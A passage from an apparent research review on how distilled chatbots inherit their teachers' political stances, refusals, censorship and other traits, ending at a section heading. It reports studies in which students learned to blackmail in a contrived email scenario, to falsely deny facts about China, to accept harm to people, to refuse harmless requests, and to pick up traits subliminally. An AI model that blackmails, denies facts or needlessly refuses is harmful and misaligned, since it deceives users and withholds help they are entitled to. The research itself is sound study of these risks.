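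Ceron and colleagues also compared the datasets with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation between a dataset's positions and its model's was 0.88. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Each correlation covers only eight issues, and the positions in the pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96. A model would match almost any of these datasets about equally well, so the correlation can't show which text it learned its positions from. The base version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, already leaned the same way as its chat versions.

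A chatbot's values can also depend on its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compare two reward models, which score answers during training. The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. In the researchers' own experiments, reducing this sort of difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Developers who train different base models on the same ChatGPT answers could therefore end up with chatbots that weigh moral considerations differently.

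Raters are another possible common cause. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They scored how closely each model's answers matched those of various groups, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Very conservative Americans | Liberal Americans |
|---|---|---|
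| AI21 j1-grande | 0.805 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta, tuned on human feedback | 0.778 | 0.788 |
| OpenAI davinci | 0.772 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003, tuned on human feedback | 0.661 | 0.721 |

At both OpenAI and AI21, the model tuned on human feedback was relatively closer to liberals' views, though AI21's shift was small. Models tuned this way also moved toward the views of educated and wealthy people. This fits the idea that similar raters produce similar chatbots, but Santurkar and colleagues didn't compare the models with the raters. The liberal lean also varied by topic. Text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training answers, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, but its answers on religion were conservative.

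Training a model to prefer true statements may also make it prefer left-leaning ones. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained Pythia reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, after removing explicitly political content. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers couldn't explain why, but GPT-3.5 had written the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

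Company guidelines explain neutral answers better than they explain a political lean. OpenAI asked for neutrality in its guidelines, and other companies had the same reason to want it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base models with their chat versions and found that neutral replies rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. Either a deliberate policy at each company or training on ChatGPT's cautious answers could have caused these increases.

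### Rewording the questions

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, objected that political scores depend on how researchers ask. They varied only the request before each of the Political Compass's 62 statements. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when they asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when they asked it to "state" its opinion. This difference is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

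Even so, GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model that Röttger and colleagues tested in the same way stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording. Rozado replied that an arrow that keeps pointing in the same direction isn't spinning. His repeated tests typically varied by only about 8 percent. That figure probably understates the effect of wording, because he drew a new random wording for every question, so the differences would partly cancel out within each test, whereas Röttger and colleagues kept one wording throughout each test. The direction of the lean therefore looks fairly reliable, but its size doesn't.

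Comparisons between languages have the same problem. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers to the original and reworded statements correlated above 0.9, but rewording changed the size of some models' political shifts between languages, and occasionally the direction.

Röttger and colleagues also pointed out that people rarely make a chatbot choose from a fixed list. When they gave the options without insisting on a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. They examined 100 invalid replies from ten models. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, typically with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". In 63, it gave arguments for both sides.

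ChatGPT's habit of avoiding opinions seems to have spread to at least one open model, Zephyr. Hugging Face built it on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model, using dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and ratings by GPT-4. Zephyr never picked an option unless the prompt required it to, while two of Mistral's own chat models picked one 76 and 71 percent of the time. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) report in *Zephyr* that an early version prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered such replies out of the dialogues, but the finished model still avoided choosing. Mistral's training differed from Hugging Face's in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

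Training on text from OpenAI's models doesn't always teach a model to decline political questions. In Rozado's tests, 33 percent of GPT-4's replies contained no usable answer, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. The rate was below 1 percent for a Mistral-based model trained on OpenHermes, a dataset written largely by GPT-4. The dataset's mix of tasks, or filtering, could explain the difference.

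### When training sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on different datasets and measured their stances during training. They used two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their 550 test questions were based on prompts written by people in 75 countries and covered 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The models gave open-ended answers, which avoids the problem of forced choices.

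Each model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get the model's stance on the topic. A model that scored 50 percent support, 40 percent neutral and 10 percent oppose on immigration would lean in favor but often avoid the question. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed 92 percent of the time.

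Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. The researchers used two datasets, Alpaca and WildChat, the second of which contains ChatGPT's replies to real users. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9 percent of training. After training on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only one point, while the share supporting immigration rose by 15.

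The datasets themselves differed in the same way. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3 percent were neutral. In a sample of these, 62 percent were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions, so refusals made up about 45 percent of all the related conversations. Bhatia and colleagues trace these refusals to GPT-3.5. In Alpaca, 67 percent of the related examples were supportive.

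This is good evidence that student models learn ChatGPT's habit of staying neutral. It also counts against a simple version of Rozado's hypothesis, because OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both datasets, yet models trained on them learned different stances. Alpaca's supportive stance isn't the same as a left lean, since the topics include religion and the death penalty. Bhatia and colleagues connect it to a general tendency of model-written data to be agreeable.

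They then trained the models further on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. One set of pairs came from UltraFeedback, with ratings by GPT-4, and another from Anthropic's human-rated data. Their conclusion that this stage rarely changes a model's values is a little too strong for UltraFeedback, which raised support for action on climate change by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another. On all three topics in their main comparison, and with all three methods, neutral answers became less common and supportive ones more common. GPT-4 rated helpfulness among other things, so it may have given refusals low scores.

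Most of the other changes were small, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. To test this, the researchers had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labeled the supporting answer as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used for Zephyr, then raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. Another method, which penalizes departures from the starting model, left that support practically unchanged. Preference training can therefore alter values, but the paired answers in ordinary preference data seldom differ enough in stance for it to do so.

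### GPT-4 as a judge

AI feedback could pass a judge model's values to a student model that never saw an answer the judge wrote. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected 63,967 prompts, including about 20,000 from ShareGPT. Four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, none of which concerns politics.

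Tunstall and colleagues turned the scores into preferences. For each prompt, they marked the answer with the highest average score as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. They had already fine-tuned Zephyr on about 200,000 of UltraChat's dialogues, and now trained it on these pairs with DPO. The loss for one pair is

L(θ) = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

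Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to an answer y, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the student, saved before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 for Zephyr, controls how close the student stays to the copy. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it is under the copy.

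For the prompt "Should we bring back the death penalty?", one answer might present both sides and decline to choose, while another argues against it. GPT-4 might give the first an average score of 4.5 and the second 4.25, because it rates the first higher for honesty about uncertainty. The balanced answer would then become the preferred response, y_w, and the argument the rejected response, y_l.

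At first the student is identical to its copy, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training makes the balanced answer twice as likely and the argument half as likely, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

GPT-4's scores don't appear in the formula, so a quarter-point lead counts as much as a three-point lead. Random errors in the ratings would tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a slight but consistent preference for balanced answers would not. If GPT-4 tended to rate arguments against the death penalty as more truthful than equally good arguments for it, the student would learn to favor the arguments against it. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judge models trained on a teacher's ratings similarly learn the teacher's bias toward its own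 answers.

The evidence on political values is incomplete. Fulay and colleagues tested UltraRM, a reward model that Cui and colleagues had trained on several human preference datasets and on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's ratings. UltraRM scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. Two reward models trained on human preferences did too, so a reward model can lean left without GPT-4's ratings. UltraRM had the largest gap between left and right scores, but it was also the largest of the three models and was trained on different data. Across the three models, the preference for left-leaning statements was strong on climate change and reversed on taxes.

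Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, not the chatbots that developers might train with them. Bhatia and colleagues measured the stances of students trained on GPT-4's ratings but didn't compare them with GPT-4's own. A direct test would have two judges with different political leanings rate the same answers, then train identical students, one on each set of ratings.

### Censorship in Chinese models

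Chinese developers could download the same public datasets of ChatGPT's answers as anyone else, but they also had to follow Chinese law. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The rules prohibit content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, and they require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release.

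Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five models from outside China refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o at 0 percent. DeepSeek's training data included web pages with OpenAI's answers, so a model can learn from such text and still refuse questions that OpenAI's models answer.

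Some models gave false information instead of refusing. Pan and Xu found that about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models in this comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

Chinese web text could explain part of the difference between Chinese and foreign models, since decades of censorship have removed information from it. If it explained all of the difference, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the others when asked in English. Their refusal rates were lower in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The two groups were also much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or a general preference for caution is a less likely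 cause.

ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version predated the new rules. This suggests that the rules increased refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

One of ChatGLM's refusals began with an apology and continued "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". This is close to ChatGPT's style, though it isn't proof of copying. A developer can keep a style of refusal and still change which questions the model refuses.

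Individual researchers, as well as governments, can change a model's politics. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on passages from conservative magazines and books, and on right-leaning answers that he had GPT-3.5 write. The model scored further to the right on the political tests after training on 6.8 million tokens, less than a twentieth of the ChatGPT text used in the largest Berkeley experiment.

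## The 2026 experiments on traits that survive filtering

Rozado changed models' politics by changing their training text, as did Bhatia's team, but neither compared different teachers' answers to the same questions. Several researchers made that comparison in 2026. Their results are the best evidence that a student model acquires behavior by imitating its teacher, and the researchers call such behavior a hereditary trait. The teachers were recent models, such as Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen, and did not include ChatGPT. The experiments therefore show what imitation can pass on, but not how much ChatGPT's text passed on in 2023.

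### Same prompts, different teachers

In June 2026, Josh Engels, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that supervised fine-tuning gives Gemini most of its safety-related behavior. They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them Google's supervised fine-tuning, but none of the later stages such as reinforcement learning. These models behaved much like the finished products on tests of misaligned decisions, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers cautioned that this may not hold for other companies' models.

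In a second post, the Google DeepMind team reported that when fine-tuning causes an unwanted behavior, deleting the training examples that show it often works surprisingly badly. To investigate why, they studied three of Gemini's habits: negative emotion, date confusion and blackmail. They provoked negative emotion by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong, and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, they gave Gemini 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. They tested for blackmail in a contrived scenario where a model handling a company's email discovers an affair that it could use as leverage.

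For the main experiment, the team drew 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, which does not have these habits. They built four training sets with the same prompts but different answers. One set kept the original answers, which DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote the answers for one of the other three. The team then trained the pretraining-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. All four students started from the same base model and were trained on the same prompts, so neither pretraining web text nor the choice of questions can explain the differences between them.

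The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed both date confusion and blackmail, but the one trained on Olmo 3's answers did not. When Kimi and GLM were the teachers, the students' scores again tended to follow theirs, though students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Google's fine-tuning prompts with Olmo 3's, and then stayed about the same whichever model wrote the answers. It also depended on the base model, since Olmo's showed much less of it than Gemini's after training on the same data. A trait can therefore appear after fine-tuning without coming from the model that wrote the answers.

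### Why deleting examples failed

The team next mixed answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with Olmo 3's original answers. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. The student doubted the date when Gemini answered only those 734 prompts, but not when Olmo 3 answered them and Gemini answered the rest. However, when the team deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the student remained about as confused as before. The same pattern appeared for blackmail when the team repeated the test with 540 prompts that had led either model to role-play.

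Suppose one prompt asks for a summary of a memo dated March 2026, and Gemini's answer questions the date. Deleting this example removes one piece of evidence for the habit of questioning dates, but leaves the student to generalize from more than 9,000 other Gemini answers when it sees such a memo. Replacing the answer with one that accepts the date and summarizes the memo removes the same evidence and also adds evidence against the habit.

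It is less clear how the remaining answers teach the habit. Some may contain mild versions that the filter misses. Or the student may infer what kind of assistant would write these answers and behave like that assistant in situations the data doesn't cover, as Anthropic's persona selection model suggests. The DeepMind researchers could not decide between these explanations. But they argued against a simple version of the second, in which the student adopts a single "Gemini" character, because the three habits responded differently to the changes.

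The blackmail results are harder to interpret than the date results. Date confusion rose smoothly as the team randomly replaced more of Olmo 3's answers with Gemini's, and only the date-related prompts had a larger effect than expected for their number. Blackmail was affected by almost every group of prompts the team tried. It increased even when they used Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset that one of the two models had refused. Role-play is therefore a plausible cause of the blackmail but probably not the only one.

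### An open replication

Another researcher repeated the work with models anyone can download, using 20,000 prompts sampled in the same proportions as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The researcher used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the first experiment, generating the answers cost about $3 and one training run cost about $30.

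In this replication, negative emotion did pass from teacher to student. The teacher was Google's Gemma 3, which is known for sounding despondent when users tell it that it is wrong, and the student was a Qwen base model. After a filter removed the 1,011 examples in which a judge model detected any negative emotion, the student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion. A stricter filter removed nearly twice as many examples but lowered the score only to 0.63. A student trained on a Llama model's answers scored well below both. The effect was mild, since most of the emotional replies scored only 1 or 2.

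Qwen might have learned from Gemma's answers that it was Gemma, and then acted out what it had read about Google's models. To test this, the researcher deleted every answer containing a word such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and trained Qwen again. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as despondent. The audits of what models call themselves would have missed this inherited despondency.

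The other two experiments compared deleting examples with replacing answers. The blackmail experiment used Gemma 4 as the teacher and Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from NVIDIA, as the student. The experiment on false denials about China used Qwen 3.5 as the teacher and the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 as the student. The denial rate is the share of documented facts that a model actively denied across 90 questions on topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs.

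| | Blackmail | False denials about China |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 100% | about 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Student trained on all of the teacher's answers | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Same, with related examples deleted | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Same, with another model answering related prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

The researcher deleted 844 role-play prompts, 4.2 percent of the total, and the blackmail rate did not fall. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen chat model removed most of the increase. Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training whichever model is the teacher, so some of the rise from 4.7 percent may have had nothing to do with Gemma. But a general weakening of safety training wouldn't explain why new answers to 4.2 percent of the prompts made so much difference.

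Blackmail didn't pass to every student. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma 4's answers blackmailed at most 1 percent of the time, and the reason is unclear. The researcher suspected that chat training had made Nemotron better at using tools and reasoning through the scenario, but the transcripts offered little evidence for this. Both students used tools inconsistently, and both engaged with the scenario.

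The China result is more striking because a classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as China-related. Llama must therefore have learned to deny facts about China mostly from Qwen's answers on other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible, which would mean the filter's definition of "related" was too narrow.

To correct the behavior, the researcher wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student's false denials fell to about 5 percent when the prompts were paired with Gemma 3's honest answers, but rose to 48 percent with Qwen's answers. The result shows that a small number of examples can override the effect of the other 20,000.

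### Subliminal learning

Another possible explanation is that a teacher's answers carry a hidden signal unrelated to their meaning. In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors described such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main experiment. A teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the experimenters removed anything that referred to owls. The student, a second copy of the same model, trained on those numbers and also came to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a similar student that said "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favorite animal.

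Cloud and co-authors also offered a theory that depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters. A simplified version goes as follows. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with parameters θ for an input x. Both models start at θ₀, and learning to love owls moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. The teacher's output for any input then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters change by

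s = η · average over x of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by the teacher's own change:

Δᵀs = η · average over x of |J(x)Δ|²

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if every input is a list of numbers. If the teacher's change affects its outputs on those inputs, the student moves partly in the same direction and may pick up the preference for owls. A student that starts with different weights differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to owls, so the guarantee no longer applies.

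Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, so a model learns little about cats from another model's number sequences.

The hereditary traits passed between models with different initial parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company but were initialized differently, and the students in the open replication came from different model families than their teachers. The DeepMind team therefore counted its results as evidence against subliminal learning.

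That argument has since become slightly weaker, because a trait can pass between models without a shared starting point, though the effect is then usually rare and weak. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small base models on number sequences from teachers that favored a particular animal. The student favored that animal more than every control student did in 97 percent of runs when the Pythia teacher and student were the same model, and in 14 percent when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo. In those runs, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when theGPT-style pair was the same model and by 2.5 points when the pair mixed Pythia and OLMo.

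Subliminal learning could therefore contribute a little to the hereditary traits but probably doesn't explain most of them. The students were also trained on ordinary answers, which give a model from any family many more clues about the teacher's attitudes than a list of numbers does.

A student model can learn such attitudes from a teacher's ordinary answers, even on a narrow subject. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model as teachers, one to accept risks of harm to people when pursuing a goal and one to avoid them. Both answered science and reasoning questions, and only questions that both could answer correctly were kept. The students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen then tested the students on choices between an operational goal and people's safety. An IBM Granite student avoided harm 51.5 percent of the time after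 learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1 percent after learning from the risk-accepting one. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and the Granite student behaved almost the same whichever of the two it learned from.

### A censored teacher with uncensored students

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, July 2026), a study by the San Francisco company CTGT, reached a different result. The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The company then tested both models with 152 pairs of questions, each matching a topic sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere. One pair asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

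On the 76 political pairs, DeepSeek's answers scored 45.45 points higher for censorship on the Chinese topics than on the matching ones. GPT-OSS did not become more censored after training on DeepSeek's outputs, as its difference went from 0.43 points to −1.39.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Semafor reports that the company sells distilled models, and its founder said that fear of inherited censorship had made financial firms reluctant to use models based on Chinese ones. The models CTGT sells don't use Chinese teachers, so its interest is indirect. CTGT published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can check its work.

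The two studies of censorship differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Open replication | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 answers to general prompts | A few hundred finance examples at most |
| Student | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, base model | GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters, finished chat model |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Extra censorship on Chinese topics compared with similar ones |
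| Result | Rose from about 1% to about 35% | No significant change |

The training data is probably the most important difference. In the Hacker News discussion *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a commenter quoted the company's write-up, which listed 220 training prompts and 176 examples based on the student's own attempts. Several critics thought it obvious that so little finance text would not change a model's views on history. The company's representative, cgorlla, replied that companies mostly distill models for narrow tasks like this one, so the result was useful even if people expected it. He added that research on subliminal learning predicted no transfer between models with different starting points.

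But training data on a narrow subject can still pass on other traits. Tang and Yen's data was also narrow, and their students were finished chat models from several families, but they started from 16,364 questions and trained their teachers specifically to differ. CTGT's result is good evidence that a small amount of finance training won't make GPT-OSS censor Chinese history, but weak evidence about training on tens of thousands of general ChatGPT conversations, as developers did in 2023.

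Differences in the student model and the measure may also have contributed. GPT-OSS already had its own chat training on how to answer sensitive questions, while the Llama base model had to learn nearly everything about being an assistant from Qwen. CTGT's measure also cancels out any habit that affects both questions in a pair. A small model that confidently denied facts about every country would score close to zero on it, but badly on the replication's measure. Such a habit probably doesn't fully explain the Llama result, because the researcher's honest baseline models made far fewer false denials.

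### Removing ChatGPT's phrases from a dataset

In 2023, developers cleaned ChatGPT's conversations mainly by deleting those that contained its name or stock refusals. The 2026 experiments suggest that such filters can remove a name or phrase but leave the attitude that went with it, which may be why Zephyr still avoided taking sides.

Even the name may survive filtering if there is enough data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model that it was GPT, had it generate training data for a Gemma student, and removed every model's name from the data. After the student trained on 100,000 examples, GPT ranked first among the identities they tested in it. The open replication's name filter did work, so the outcome may depend on the amount and type of text. Dong and colleagues also found that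 traits undetected in students trained on small samples could appear with larger ones, so a trial on a few thousand examples might wrongly suggest that a filter had worked.

A better approach is to keep the prompts that drew out ChatGPT's habit and replace the answers. For example, a developer who dislikes ChatGPT's refusals of harmless requests would keep those requests and supply helpful answers. Kim and Kim did something similar when they replaced stock refusals with explanations.

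The new answers need to be written from scratch. When Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers, students of the cautious teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the other teacher, and the paraphrasing models sometimes added shifts of their own. A developer who replaces ChatGPT's answers with another chatbot's may likewise exchange one company's habits for another's, which is a reason to pay people to write at least the most important answers.

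It can also be hard to tell which prompts to replace. Few people would have guessed that training on role-play answers would teach a model to blackmail, and the DeepMind team found this only by testing several groups of prompts. ChatGPT's habit of balancing both sides of political questions may likewise depend partly on its answers to nonpolitical questions.

Further training on preferences can change a student's behavior without erasing what it learned from its teacher. Tang and Yen applied the same general safety training to two Qwen students, one taught by the harm-accepting teacher and the other by the original, unmodified teacher. Both became more cautious, but the first still avoided harm only 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the second. Companies that built on imitation data in 2023 could therefore have improved a model's behavior later without removing all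 of the influence of ChatGPT's text.

Refusals may be easier to remove than these other traits. On two tests of harmful requests, Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between students of the cautious and harm-accepting teachers. Dong and colleagues told a teacher to be evil and trained students on number sequences it wrote. The students gave many more unsafe answers to open questions, but they began replies to harmful requests with refusal phrases such as "Sorry" about as often as before. Deleting ChatGPT's refusals may therefore work fairly well against its stock refusal phrases, even if the remaining answers still carry some of its caution.

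## Shared training data and shared failures

The 2026 experiments tested one student at a time. If many developers train on the same teacher's answers, their chatbots may also fail on the same requests, so a user who gets a bad answer from one would gain little by trying another. Most of the theory about such shared failures comes from research on hiring.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

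Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. They proved that the firms can still hire worse employees when both use it.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Candidate A is worth 10 to either firm, B is worth 5 and C is worth nothing. A ranking is either correct (A, B, C) or wrongly puts A last (B, C, A). Each firm's own ranking is wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of the other firm's. The algorithm's ranking is wrong 10 percent of the time. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

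If both firms use the algorithm, they hire A and B when it is right, for a total value of 15, and B and C when it is wrong, for a total of 5. The average total is 14. If each firm uses its own ranking, they miss A only when both rankings are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time, so the average total is 14.1. The table shows the average value per firm.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
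|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 7.05 | 6.85 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 7.85 | 7.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 7.00 each, although each would get 7.05 if neither used it.

Independent rankings help because the firm that hires second reassesses the candidates the first firm passed over. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. After its first hire, the committee could take the runner-up or meet again the next day and draw up a new list. Under their conditions, the new list is better.

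Their proof assumes that both firms value each candidate equally, that candidates accept any offer, and that the firms' own rankings are equally accurate and err independently. It also requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the person at the top of either list is still better on average than the person ranked second on that list. Finally, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

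Some common models of ranking errors always meet the conditions, but sharing a ranking makes no difference under the Plackett-Luce model. A sufficiently accurate algorithm beats independent judgment. In the example above, an algorithm that missed A only 5 percent of the time would raise the total to 14.5. The losses can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a loss of about 4 percent in one case with three candidates. In a case with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552.

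### Systemic failure and the measure H

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied how monoculture hurts employers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied its effects on applicants and extended the idea to systems that aren't identical but share parts, such as training data. Chatbots trained on the same ChatGPT conversations fit this broader definition.

A person suffers a systemic failure when every system they deal with fails them, for example when every employer's software rejects their résumé. Inaccurate systems will sometimes all fail the same person by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that chance predicts:

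H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here fᵢ is the share of people that system i fails. If the failures are independent, H is 1. Suppose two systems are used on the same four people, and each fails two of them. If the failures were independent, we would expect both systems to fail a quarter of the people. If both fail the same two people, that share is a half and H is 2. If they fail different people, no one is failed by both and H is 0.

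The component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components will produce more systemic failures. To test it for training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. They compared models trained on the same records with models that each got their own random sample of the same size from the same source. They used 1,000 German credit contracts, a US census survey of 3.6 million people and a set of law school data. They tried four kinds of model and averaged each result over 25 runs.

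H was generally higher when the models shared training records, even though their error rates were almost the same either way. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the samples grew, because models learn much the same thing from two large random samples of one source.

Despite that last result, two developers who collect large, separate sets of ChatGPT's answers would both copy its mistakes, such as refusals of harmless requests. Adding more records helped in these experiments because the records contained real outcomes, which corrected the chance errors in a small sample.

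Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on H, the measure of shared failures. Bommasani and colleagues adapted the image model CLIP to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, and the language model RoBERTa to classify four kinds of text. They expected H to be higher when the adapted models kept more of the original parameters.

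In the image tests, models trained from scratch had the highest H, although they shared no foundation model. This may be because they had seen only the celebrity photos and had all learned the same quirks from them. Among the models built on CLIP, H was higher when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on CLIP's output than when they fine-tuned all of CLIP.

The text results were closer to the prediction, since H was again higher when RoBERTa was left unchanged than when it was fine-tuned. But a method that changed only 0.08 percent of the parameters gave about the same H as changing them all. So knowing only that two chatbots derive from LLaMA is a poor guide to how much their failures overlap.

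### Three assistants and one harmless request

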